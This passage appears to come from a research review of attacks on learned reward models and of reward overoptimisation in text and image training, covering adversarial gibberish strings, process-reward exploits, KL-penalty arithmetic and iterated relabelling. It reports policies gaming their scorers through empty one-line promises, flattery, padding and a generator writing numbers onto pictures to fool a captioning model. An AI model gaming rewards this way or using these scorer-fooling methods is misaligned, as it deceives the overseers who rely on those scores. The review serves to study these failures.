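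TextFooler's low rates are consistent with the earlier results on preserving meaning. Swapping synonyms rarely makes an answer much better or worse, so it rarely creates a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly. Adv-RM doesn't have to preserve an original answer, so it can write a bad one.

The attack found a different weakness in each reward model, but other runs might have found other weaknesses. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a high-reward pattern and repeat it, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that their attack's answers lack variety.

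The attacks also transferred poorly between models. Those on the Skywork model worked only weakly on other models, and those on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. The method partly explains this. When the 340-billion-parameter model was the target, the 70-billion-parameter model was the second reward model, so the policy received more reward for answers that the smaller model scored low and very little for exploiting a weakness that both models shared. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss shared weaknesses, so the poor transfer is weak evidence that such weaknesses are rare.

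A language model used in place of human judges could also mislead evaluators if it shares the reward model's weaknesses. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, but the language model Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The reward model was built on a Llama model, so the judge may have had some of the same weaknesses.

### Scoring a solution step by step

Tiwari and colleagues found 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed mathematics solutions from 0.237 to 0.954 on Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", even though a process reward model scores each step of a solution, which should make it harder to fool with a good-looking ending. The same tokens also worked on eight solutions from the following year's competition, which the search had not used,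 raising their average score from 0.305 to 0.924. An attacker could therefore find such a string once and attach it to new wrong solutions.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to how it combines the scores of the steps. If the steps score *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, then

Skywork's overall score = *r*ₙ, and Qwen's overall score = min(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ).

Skywork's model estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so its last estimate is the overall score. Qwen's model is meant to find the first mistake, so the lowest step score is the overall score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, an attacker who raises the last score to 0.95 raises the overall score to 0.95 under Skywork's rule but leaves it at 0.3 under Qwen's. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score also lowers the scores of other steps.

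Taking the minimum clearly makes this kind of attack harder, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model also largely resisted the attack, even though it uses the last step's score instead of the minimum. The attack also placed its tokens after the solution for Skywork's models, but between the question and the solution for Qwen's.

Using the lowest step score also doesn't explain why a single added token cut Qwen's score from 0.658 to 0.355, even though the search was meant to raise it. Perhaps any insertion at that point disturbs the model, or perhaps the search was poor. The sample is very small. On the eight solutions from the following year, Qwen's score started lower, at 0.287, and one token raised it slightly, to 0.309. A better test would attack the same Qwen model twice, once using the lowest step score and once using the last.

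Taking the minimum step score offers even less protection when a policy writes the whole solution. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so the safest solution is a short one with nothing to get wrong. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on Qwen's scores converged on its one-sentence promise within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The scores from Qwen's model also depend little on whether a solution answers the question. Removing the question lowered them by only 0.07 on average.

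A policy trained on the smaller Skywork model's scores wrote elaborate solutions instead. Its average score rose above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training, the policy had averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it can't have come mainly from better reasoning, because so few answers were correct.

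Qwen's process reward model can detect some mistakes. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer matched it, the model's scores fell by 0.85 on average, and Skywork's fell by 0.45. Their conclusion that current process reward models detect fluency instead of checking reasoning is therefore too strong for Qwen's model, although a policy can still get a perfect score by writing nothing that could contain a mistake.

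### From helpfulness and mathematics to moral value

None of these attacks targeted a model built purely for moral judgment. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, 2021) describes one such model, Delphi, which rates "helping a friend" as good but "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi's training data contained 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations.

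Similar weaknesses seem likely in models like this, which are also language models that learn from a limited set of human judgments. TOMPA's strings worked on prompts ranging from factual questions to creative writing, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on the subject. Reward models already make some moral judgments, such as scoring a refusal above a guide to generating slurs. The mathematics results are less relevant because they depend partly on how a model combines the scores of separate steps.

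The closest direct evidence comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies, of roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, were small enough to test in full, so a weak search could not have caused the study to miss errors among these answers.

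The highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible. One model's top answers included "love" and "wonder", while another ranked "freedom" first. The worst errors were among the lowest-scoring answers. The model that ranked "freedom" first scored "homosexuals" below all but one of its tokens, which include fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear too often in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training.

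A policy trained on such a score could learn to avoid mentioning these groups even if no one attacked the model. The highest-scoring single tokens were sensible, which suggests that an attacker limited to one token has little room to find nonsense with a very high score, whereas TOMPA's responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Christian and colleagues also used GCG to search longer answers and found similar biases in them.

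Language models' moral verdicts can change even when no optimiser is used to find the edits. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) made small edits to people's accounts of personal conflicts, then asked four language models who was at fault. Adding a trivial detail, such as that a conversation took place over breakfast, changed 6.9% of the verdicts. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted changed 11.6%.

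If each trivial detail independently had a 7% chance of changing the verdict, an attacker who tried 20 of them would succeed 77% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the changes are likely concentrated in borderline cases. Other people's opinions are also some evidence, though weak, about who was at fault, so some of the verdict changes they cause may be reasonable.

To attack a moral value model properly, an evaluator would need to check whether each edit changes the right verdict. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) is a possible starting point. It contains 200 pairs of moral scenarios that differ by small edits, and people checked that half of the edits reverse the right verdict and half leave it unchanged. The evaluator could measure a model's ordinary error rate on these pairs, then run a token search from the same scenarios and have people judge the results in the same way.

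The gibberish results matter more when a moral value model is used to train a policy than when it is only used to classify text. Labelling a string of nonsense "acceptable" is hardly a mistake, because the string describes no wrongdoing. But if a developer trains a policy to maximise the same classifier's score, and nonsense scores higher than any good deed, training rewards the policy more for writing nonsense than for describing good deeds.

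## Policies trained against a text reward model

In ordinary training, the policy samples its own answers one token at a time and the reward model scores only those answers, so the policy cannot exploit nonsense that it never writes. How easily training finds a bad input therefore depends on how probable the input is under the model that training starts from. TOMPA needed its translation table to get around this limit.

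### The cost of improbable text

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which needs no training. The starting model generates *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose one answer in 200 opens with "What a great question!" and the reward model scores flattery too highly. Among 1,000 answers, about five will open this way, and one of those may well be chosen. But if a string of nonsense has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, 1,000 samples will almost certainly not include it, however high its score would be.

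The usual measure of how far a method has moved away from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, on which the KL penalty is based:

KL = Σ *P(x)* · log( *P(x)* / *Q(x)* ).

*Q(x)* is the probability that the starting model writes answer *x*, *P(x)* is the probability that the new policy does, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If the starting model shows some behavior in one of every 200 answers, a policy that shows it in every answer has a KL divergence from the starting model of at least log 200, or about 5.3 nats.

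For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This gives 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used *n* up to 60,000, which gives only 10 nats. Each further nat takes almost three times as many samples.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. To restrain it, developers often train the policy to maximise

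average reward − *b* · KL,

where *b* sets the size of the KL penalty. The best possible policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*s(x)*/*b*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With *b* = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. An answer with an original probability of exp(−*L*) that scores *G* points more than usual becomes common only if *G*/*b* is greater than *L*. In other words, the exploit pays only if *b* is below about *G*/*L*.

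### When rare answers have enormous scores

A KL penalty fails if some improbable answers have large enough scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. They write the reward model's score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the answer's true quality and *X* is the error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than any exponential:

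e^(*tx*) · Pr(*X* > *x*) → ∞ for every *t* > 0.

People's wealth is distributed roughly like this, and their heights are not.

If the starting model's score *X* is heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any limit on KL divergence from that model, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. One such policy produces answers that score above *t* with probability *c*/*t*, where *t* is a very high score. These answers raise the average score by about *c* points or more. Producing them adds at most about (*c*/*t*) · log(1/Pr(*X* > *t*)) nats of KL divergence, which shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

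For example, suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³, so scores above 1,000 have a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. If it instead produces scores above a million 0.001% of the time, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Almost all of the policy's answers are the same as before, and the rest can be worthless, so its true quality may be no better than the starting model's.

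Light-tailed scores behave differently. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of answers costs about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that a limit on KL then also limits the average score, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does. They also proved a more optimistic result. If *X* and *V* are light-tailed and independent, and *V* has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks:

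E[*V*] → ∞ as *b* → 0.

Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption. In one of the paper's counterexamples, answers of middling quality have large, normally distributed errors and all other answers have none. Selecting for ever higher scores then favors middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, so average quality returns to its starting level even though neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed.

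### Searching for heavy tails in a real reward model

Kwa and colleagues then examined Starling 7B, an open reward model. Its scores for 16,000 answers written by the chat model Llama 2 7B looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. For 30,000 strings of random tokens, the evidence for light tails was ambiguous.

Sampling reveals little about extremely rare answers, so they also searched for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens, using a faster variant of GCG. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own answers. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7, or about −10.1 per token. Picking each token uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4 per token, so Llama was about as unlikely to produce the string as random picking would be.

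Suppose a policy uses this string for 1% of its answers and otherwise writes as before. The cost and the gain are

KL ≈ 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) = 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats,

gain = 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026 points.

The paper has some sign errors in this calculation, but its results match these. For the same 13.35 nats, a developer could always take the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers. If the scores are normally distributed, that would raise the average score by about five standard deviations.

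The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find much higher scores. TOMPA later found such scores on other reward models, so its strings are a harder test of the KL penalty.

### What gibberish would cost a policy

TOMPA's best attack beat GPT-5's answers by 26 points on average, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. If each token takes 10 nats, as in the Starling search, a full-length response takes about 20,500 nats. The 26-point gain then outweighs a penalty of *b* points per nat only if *b* is below 26/20,500, or about 0.0013.

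The true KL divergence is probably much lower, because the winning strings repeat a few fragments and language models predict repetition well. Suppose the first 50 tokens contribute 10 nats each and the remaining 1,998 contribute half a nat each. The total is then about 1,500 nats, and the reward gained from the exploit exceeds the KL penalty if *b* is below 0.017. A policy that varies its gibberish also has a lower KL divergence than one that always writes the same string.

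Some published experiments use penalties below both thresholds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi set *b* to 0.0001 in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their reinforcement learning. These are research settings, so they are weak evidence about the penalties in commercial training.

A value of *b* is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving *b*. Some training methods, including TOMPA's, divide each reward by the standard deviation of its group of answers, which makes the effective penalty *b* times that standard deviation. The effective penalty therefore weakens if a policy settles on one trick and all its answers get similar scores.

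Even with no penalty, the policy would never write a gibberish string with a probability of exp(−1,500) by chance. Training would have to reach the string through a series of texts, each probable enough for the current policy to write and each scoring higher than the last.

Kwa and colleagues built an artificial reward that provides such a path. They took an ordinary reward model's score, added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared, and trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the total. The software adjusted *b* to keep the KL near a target. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. By the end, it was repeating "the" over and over and scoring above a billion. Capping the rewards would have prevented this, but the experiment shows that small rewarded steps can lead from fluent text to nonsense despite a KL penalty.

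Real reward models may not offer such an easy path. On the Llama-based Skywork model, random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and so did TOMPA's winning strings when Zhang and colleagues shortened them. A policy that drifted from good answers towards gibberish would therefore probably lose reward long before it gained any, and training would push it back. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the scores of text between good answers and the winning gibberish.

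### Fluent answers that score too well

A policy can learn to write bad answers in ordinary language far more easily than gibberish. Many different answers would flatter the user, for example, and how easily the policy can learn to flatter depends on their combined probability. The table compares two invented examples of bad answers in ordinary language with the gibberish, treating all the scores as if they were on the same scale.

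| What the policy does in every answer | Cost in nats | Gain in points | Pays if *b* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes at great length, which the starting model does once in 50 answers | 3.9 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Opens with flattery, which the starting model does once in 200 answers | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Writes a TOMPA string, if repetition is cheap | 1,500 | 26 | 0.017 |
| Writes the best Starling string | 1,340 | 2.6 | 0.0019 |
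| Writes a TOMPA string, at 10 nats per token | 20,500 | 26 | 0.0013 |

A penalty of *b* = 0.02 would remove the incentive to produce any of the gibberish, but it would not stop the flattery or the padding. A penalty large enough to stop those would also prevent many real improvements, since an unusually clear or careful answer may be just as rare under the starting model.

Developers do see this kind of exploit. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies sometimes wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results. Reward models favour style often enough that RM-Bench, a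 public test of them, includes pairs that check for it. According to *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), these pairs test whether a model rewards features such as length and formatting over substance.

The one-sentence promise that an ordinary policy learned to write for Qwen's process reward model also belongs here.

### How true quality rises and then falls

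Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

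The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score was still rising. This last stage is called overoptimisation. With *d* = √KL, the gold score followed

*d* (α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*d* (α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, for example, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, which best-of-*n* would need about 200 billion samples to reach. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

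Larger reward models and more labels both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like ending training early. It made the policy stop moving sooner but did not improve quality at any given KL. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so the two methods have different safe KL limits.

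Quality falls only if the reward model makes worse errors on the kind of text that the policy is moving towards. If the error were independent noise with a normal distribution and the same variance as true quality, quality would still rise by half a point, on average, for every point of reward gained. Gao and colleagues suggest that the errors get worse when answers leave the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the length at which readers lose patience.

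Kwa and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. Their theorem rules out overoptimisation when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but overoptimisation still occurs with reward models that appear light-tailed. They think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. Overoptimisation can therefore happen without extreme scores, and a light-tailed reward model is not necessarily safe to optimise against.

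Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, and says it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train the policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

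### How much optimisation the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given number of labels can justify. In their model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the average true gain cannot exceed

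σ · √( 2 · min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } ).

The factor *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. It represents how well labels for one prompt carry over to others. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit.

With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 1, the logarithm is 13.3 nats and the gain is at most 5.2σ. With *p* = 0.001, they fall to 6.4 nats and 3.6σ. Collecting ten times as many labels adds only about 2.3 nats to the useful budget.

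To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers (about 8 nats). The highest true gain grew in line with √(log *M*). For the smallest models, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 80.3% for √*M*. Tests on larger reward models favoured √(log *M*) more clearly.

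If this model is roughly right, even a large set of labels justifies a budget of only about 6 to 13 nats. That is enough for a policy to adopt either of the fluent tricks in the table but far too little for it to write gibberish regularly, since using the Starling string just 1% of the time would take the whole budget. These figures come from simulated labels and from two methods, best-of-*n* sampling and a related one that reweights existing answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and trained policies to future work.

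### Correcting exploits with fresh labels

Instead of keeping the reward model fixed while the policy changes, developers can collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model, and continue training the policy. Supporters of this approach say that the argument from adversarial inputs relies on too high a standard, because a reward model only needs to be right, on average, about the texts that the current policy writes. They think more labels can fix a reward model that is easy to fool. For example, if the policy starts flattering everyone, they expect raters to notice the flattery and mark it down, so that the next reward model stops rewarding it.

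Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy travels a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

*k* · (*d*/*k*) · (α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d* (α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

The gain from *k* rounds of retraining, relative to one round, is β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to two gains about 0.69β*d*, and going from two to four gains the same amount again.

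Wolf and colleagues tested the idea over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, and training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

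Results also depended on where the policy restarted. Policies that carried over learning from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. A developer could compromise by returning to the last version from before the exploit appeared and retraining it with the corrected reward model. This would avoid building on behaviour that the old reward model had wrongly reinforced, but it would take more computation and labels.

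The reply assumes that raters can keep up with the policy. Suppose a policy writes 512 answers at each training step and settles on an exploit within 100 steps, for about 51,000 answers in total. If 20 raters each judge one pair of answers a minute, they need about 21 hours to get through them all. But if the policy writes the same empty promise every time, raters can spot it in the first few answers. Developers can also pause training until the labels arrive. Keeping up is therefore mainly a matter of expense, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated labelling as effective but naturally expensive and slow.

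The number of labels needed depends on how well each correction generalises. If marking down flattery in cooking advice also teaches the reward model to discount it in legal advice, a modest number may be enough. If most exploits need their own correction, the number could become impractical. Retraining failed to protect Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier, which is discouraging, but their search could produce any picture, whereas a policy mostly writes text close to what it wrote before. Wolf and colleagues' results are more relevant and more encouraging, though they come from small models and only four rounds. Teaching a policy abilities that the starting model lacks would probably take much longer training, and therefore many more labels.

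The reply also assumes, less plausibly, that raters notice the exploit. They would notice gibberish at once, but gibberish is the exploit an ordinary policy is least likely to write. The exploits it can find are fluent, and some of them fool people too. If raters prefer a long, confident, wrong answer to a short correct one, new labels will reinforce the error. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. Neither their experiments nor those of Wolf and colleagues can measure this problem, because the labels come from a model whose scores are treated as the truth.

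## Value models that score images

Developers also train image generators against learned scorers. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes one scorer, PickScore, trained on about 500,000 human choices between generated pictures. A developer can train a generator to produce pictures that PickScore rates highly. This is the closest continuous counterpart to training a policy against a text reward model. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the scorer's gradient can guide the training directly. If attacks on image classifiers are a good guide to how optimisation affects value models, these generators should learn to add invisible noise that raises the score.

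### How the score reaches the generator's weights

Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. It starts with random noise and removes some of it in each of about 50 steps, guided by the prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. For a given starting noise, the whole calculation is continuous, so a tiny change to one of the generator's weights makes a tiny change to the finished picture *x*, and therefore to its score *s(x)*.

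For a single weight θ, the chain rule gives

∂*s*/∂θ = Σ (∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ) · (∂*x*ᵢ/∂θ),

where the sum runs over all the pixel values *x*ᵢ. The terms ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ make up the same gradient that an attacker uses against an image classifier. The attacker would change the pixels directly, but training changes the weights instead, and ∂*x*ᵢ/∂θ gives the effect of the weight on each pixel value.

Suppose a toy generator has one weight, θ, and draws one pixel with brightness θ × 0.5, where 0.5 is the starting noise. If the score rises by 3 per unit of brightness, it rises by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 per unit of θ. Training therefore increases θ, and the pixel gets brighter.

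Two groups trained Stable Diffusion this way. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. Storing every intermediate value for 50 steps would have taken about a terabyte of memory. Both groups instead trained a small add-on to the weights and recomputed intermediate values when needed, which cut AlignProp's memory use to 15 gigabytes.

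Sampling text breaks this chain. Suppose a policy gives "tea" a probability of 60% and "coffee" 40%, and the random draw produces "tea". If a small change to the weights had raised "tea" to 61%, the same draw would still have produced "tea" and the same score. The slope of the score with respect to the weights is therefore zero, except where the draw switches to "coffee" and the score jumps. The reward model still has a gradient at the embedding of "tea", but changing the policy's weights can't move that embedding, because it comes from a fixed table.

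The average score does change smoothly. If "tea" scores 2 and "coffee" scores 1, raising "tea" from 60% to 61% raises the average from 1.60 to 1.61. Reinforcement learning estimates this slope from samples, using

∇E[*s*] = E[ *s(x)* · ∇log *P(x)* ],

where *P(x)* is the probability that the policy produces *x*. This needs each sample's score but not the scorer's gradient. The estimate is noisy, because each sample supplies only one number about the scorer, whereas the gradient supplies one for every pixel value.

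Reinforcement learning works on image generators too. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step of noise removal as a random choice with a known probability. Its method, DDPO, uses only the scores, so researchers can train the same generator against the same scorer with and without the scorer's gradient and measure how much the gradient helps.

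Training an image generator with the scorer's gradient is much faster than training it with the scores alone. One common scorer, the LAION aesthetic predictor, rates pictures from 1 to 10 and was trained on 176,000 human ratings. DDPO, which uses only the scores, raised the average rating to 7.4 after scoring 50,000 pictures. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT, which uses the gradient, was more than 200 times as fast. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that AlignProp, which also uses the gradient, was 25 times as data-efficient. These figures roughly indicate how much speed a text policy loses because sampling tokens blocks the gradient.

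### When the pictures got worse

All of these methods can overoptimise.

| Training method | Scorer | When the trouble appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp, with the gradient passing through all 50 steps | Not specified | Within two passes through the training prompts | The generator drew the same picture for every prompt |
| DRaFT | LAION aesthetic predictor | Within a run of about 8,000 pictures | The pictures became nearly identical |
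| DDPO | ImageReward, trained on human rankings | Within 25,000 scored pictures, for one prompt of four | The rating from a second scorer fell |
| Reinforcement learning on Janus-Pro | HPS, trained on human choices | Soon after 1,200 training steps | Most quality measures collapsed |

The last row comes from *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's generator, Janus-Pro, generates each image as a sequence of tokens, so the training had to use reinforcement learning. The rows report different quantities and use different scorers, so they can't establish which method is safest.

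*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as less prone to overoptimisation but says it needs more samples. It may seem less prone only because it raises the score more slowly. After equally long training, the average aesthetic rating was 8.94 for AlignProp and 7.18 for DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, so a comparison at that point is between a heavily optimised generator and a lightly optimised one. The higher score also doesn't necessarily mean worse pictures. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained generators with both methods on a human-preference scorer, people judged AlignProp's picture to be of better quality in 82.4% of comparisons.

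AlignProp avoided its early collapse by passing the gradient back through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50. DRaFT usually passes it back through only the last step. This raised the average score on the scorer Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) from 0.270 to 0.347, while using all 50 steps raised it only to 0.303. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew out of control over many steps, so the lower score with all 50 was partly a failure to optimise.

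The most effective brake they tried was to shrink the add-on after training. If *W* is an original weight matrix and *A* is the add-on, the generator uses

*W* + *cA*,

with *c* between 0 and 1. At *c* = 0 it is the original generator, and at *c* = 1 it is the fully trained one. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the pictures had really improved. For a given HPSv2 score, shrinking the add-on preserved more of the PickScore than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

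PickScore is an imperfect check, because it and HPSv2 started from the same image-reading network and may share its errors. But the two scorers do differ, since training on PickScore raised the average HPSv2 score only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Some of the remaining gain may reflect legitimate differences in what the scorers measure, and some is probably error.

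Other remedies worked less well. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training didn't prevent the collapse into near-identical pictures, and a bonus for variety made the pictures overly stylised. Hong and colleagues made steadier progress by combining a human-preference scorer with one that detects the requested objects, but the colours were still unrealistic.

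The score alone doesn't show how badly a generator's pictures have degraded. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) shows two generators with similar scores, one that produces varied pictures matching the prompts and one whose pictures have lost both variety and meaning. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that keeps updating the scorer as the generator changes. Both reached a PickScore of about 22.8, but the second method's pictures won 70% of the comparisons on image quality.

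### Invisible noise or visible quirks

Nearly all the reported failures are easy to see. HPS gives high scores to vivid colour, and the generators that Hong and colleagues trained on it produced oversaturated pictures. A generator trained on an object detector's scores drew plain scenes with the object in the middle. Generators trained with DRaFT sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that training on PickScore produced more sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures, even for innocent prompts, and traced this to the many prompts for such pictures in PickScore's training data.

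These failures are far more like the padding and flattery of text policies than like attacks on image classifiers. The optimiser exaggerates something that people often liked in the training data, as it does when text policies learn to pad and flatter.

Black and colleagues wanted a generator to draw the right number of animals. They had LLaVA, a model that takes in pictures and writes text, describe each picture, and they rewarded the generator when the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA described it as six turtles. The generator, trained with DDPO, learned this exploit from scores alone, though any person checking the pictures would have noticed it at once.

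Some apparent exploits are less clearly scoring errors. *MIRA* (2025) describes a method that optimises the starting noise for a single image without changing the generator's weights. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the method produced a picture with a high aesthetic score and no fly. But the aesthetic predictor rates only beauty and doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score may have been correct.

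Hong and colleagues also found duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head under every scorer they tried. They call these errors a universal form of reward hacking, which seems too strong. In 202 pairs of one sound and one visibly flawed picture, HPS scored the sound picture higher 108 times, about as often as expected by chance. If extra limbs don't affect a score, training neither encourages nor discourages them, and many of the errors could be left over from the original generator. Training also raised realism on WISE, a benchmark for image generators, from 0.355 to between 0.41 and 0.48. The aesthetic predictor is more worrying because it scored the flawed picture higher in 118 of the 202 pairs, which would be unlikely by chance.

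Clark and colleagues provide the best direct comparison with the classic image attacks. They trained Stable Diffusion to fool an ImageNet classifier, using a prompt for a mouse and giving the highest reward when the classifier labelled the image as a cat. An attacker who can adjust pixels would do this with changes too small to see, but the trained generator produced mouse-shaped animals with cat-like textures. The classifier was the usual kind of target and the gradient was available, so the changes must have been visible because of what the optimiser was allowed to change.

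A pixel attack computes a separate perturbation for each picture, but a generator has to produce its exploit for many prompts and starting noises with one set of weights, which it learned by imitating ordinary pictures. It can easily draw fur, but may have difficulty producing a precise pattern of noise matched to each picture. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the cat-like pictures may also have contained invisible changes that helped fool the classifier.

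Noise does appear when the optimiser has finer control. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) warns that methods which optimise a single picture's pixels, or the compressed numbers that encode it, tend to raise the score with meaningless noise. Black and colleagues also got visible noise by rewarding pictures that were hard to compress, but noise really is hard to compress, so the problem there was the choice of reward.

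Published reports probably undercount invisible exploits. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in score while people judge the pictures worse. Invisible noise can't meet that definition, because people would judge the picture as good as before. For the same reason, the noise does little harm in a trained generator beyond making the score less informative. It matters much more when someone uses it to get a particular forbidden picture past a filter.

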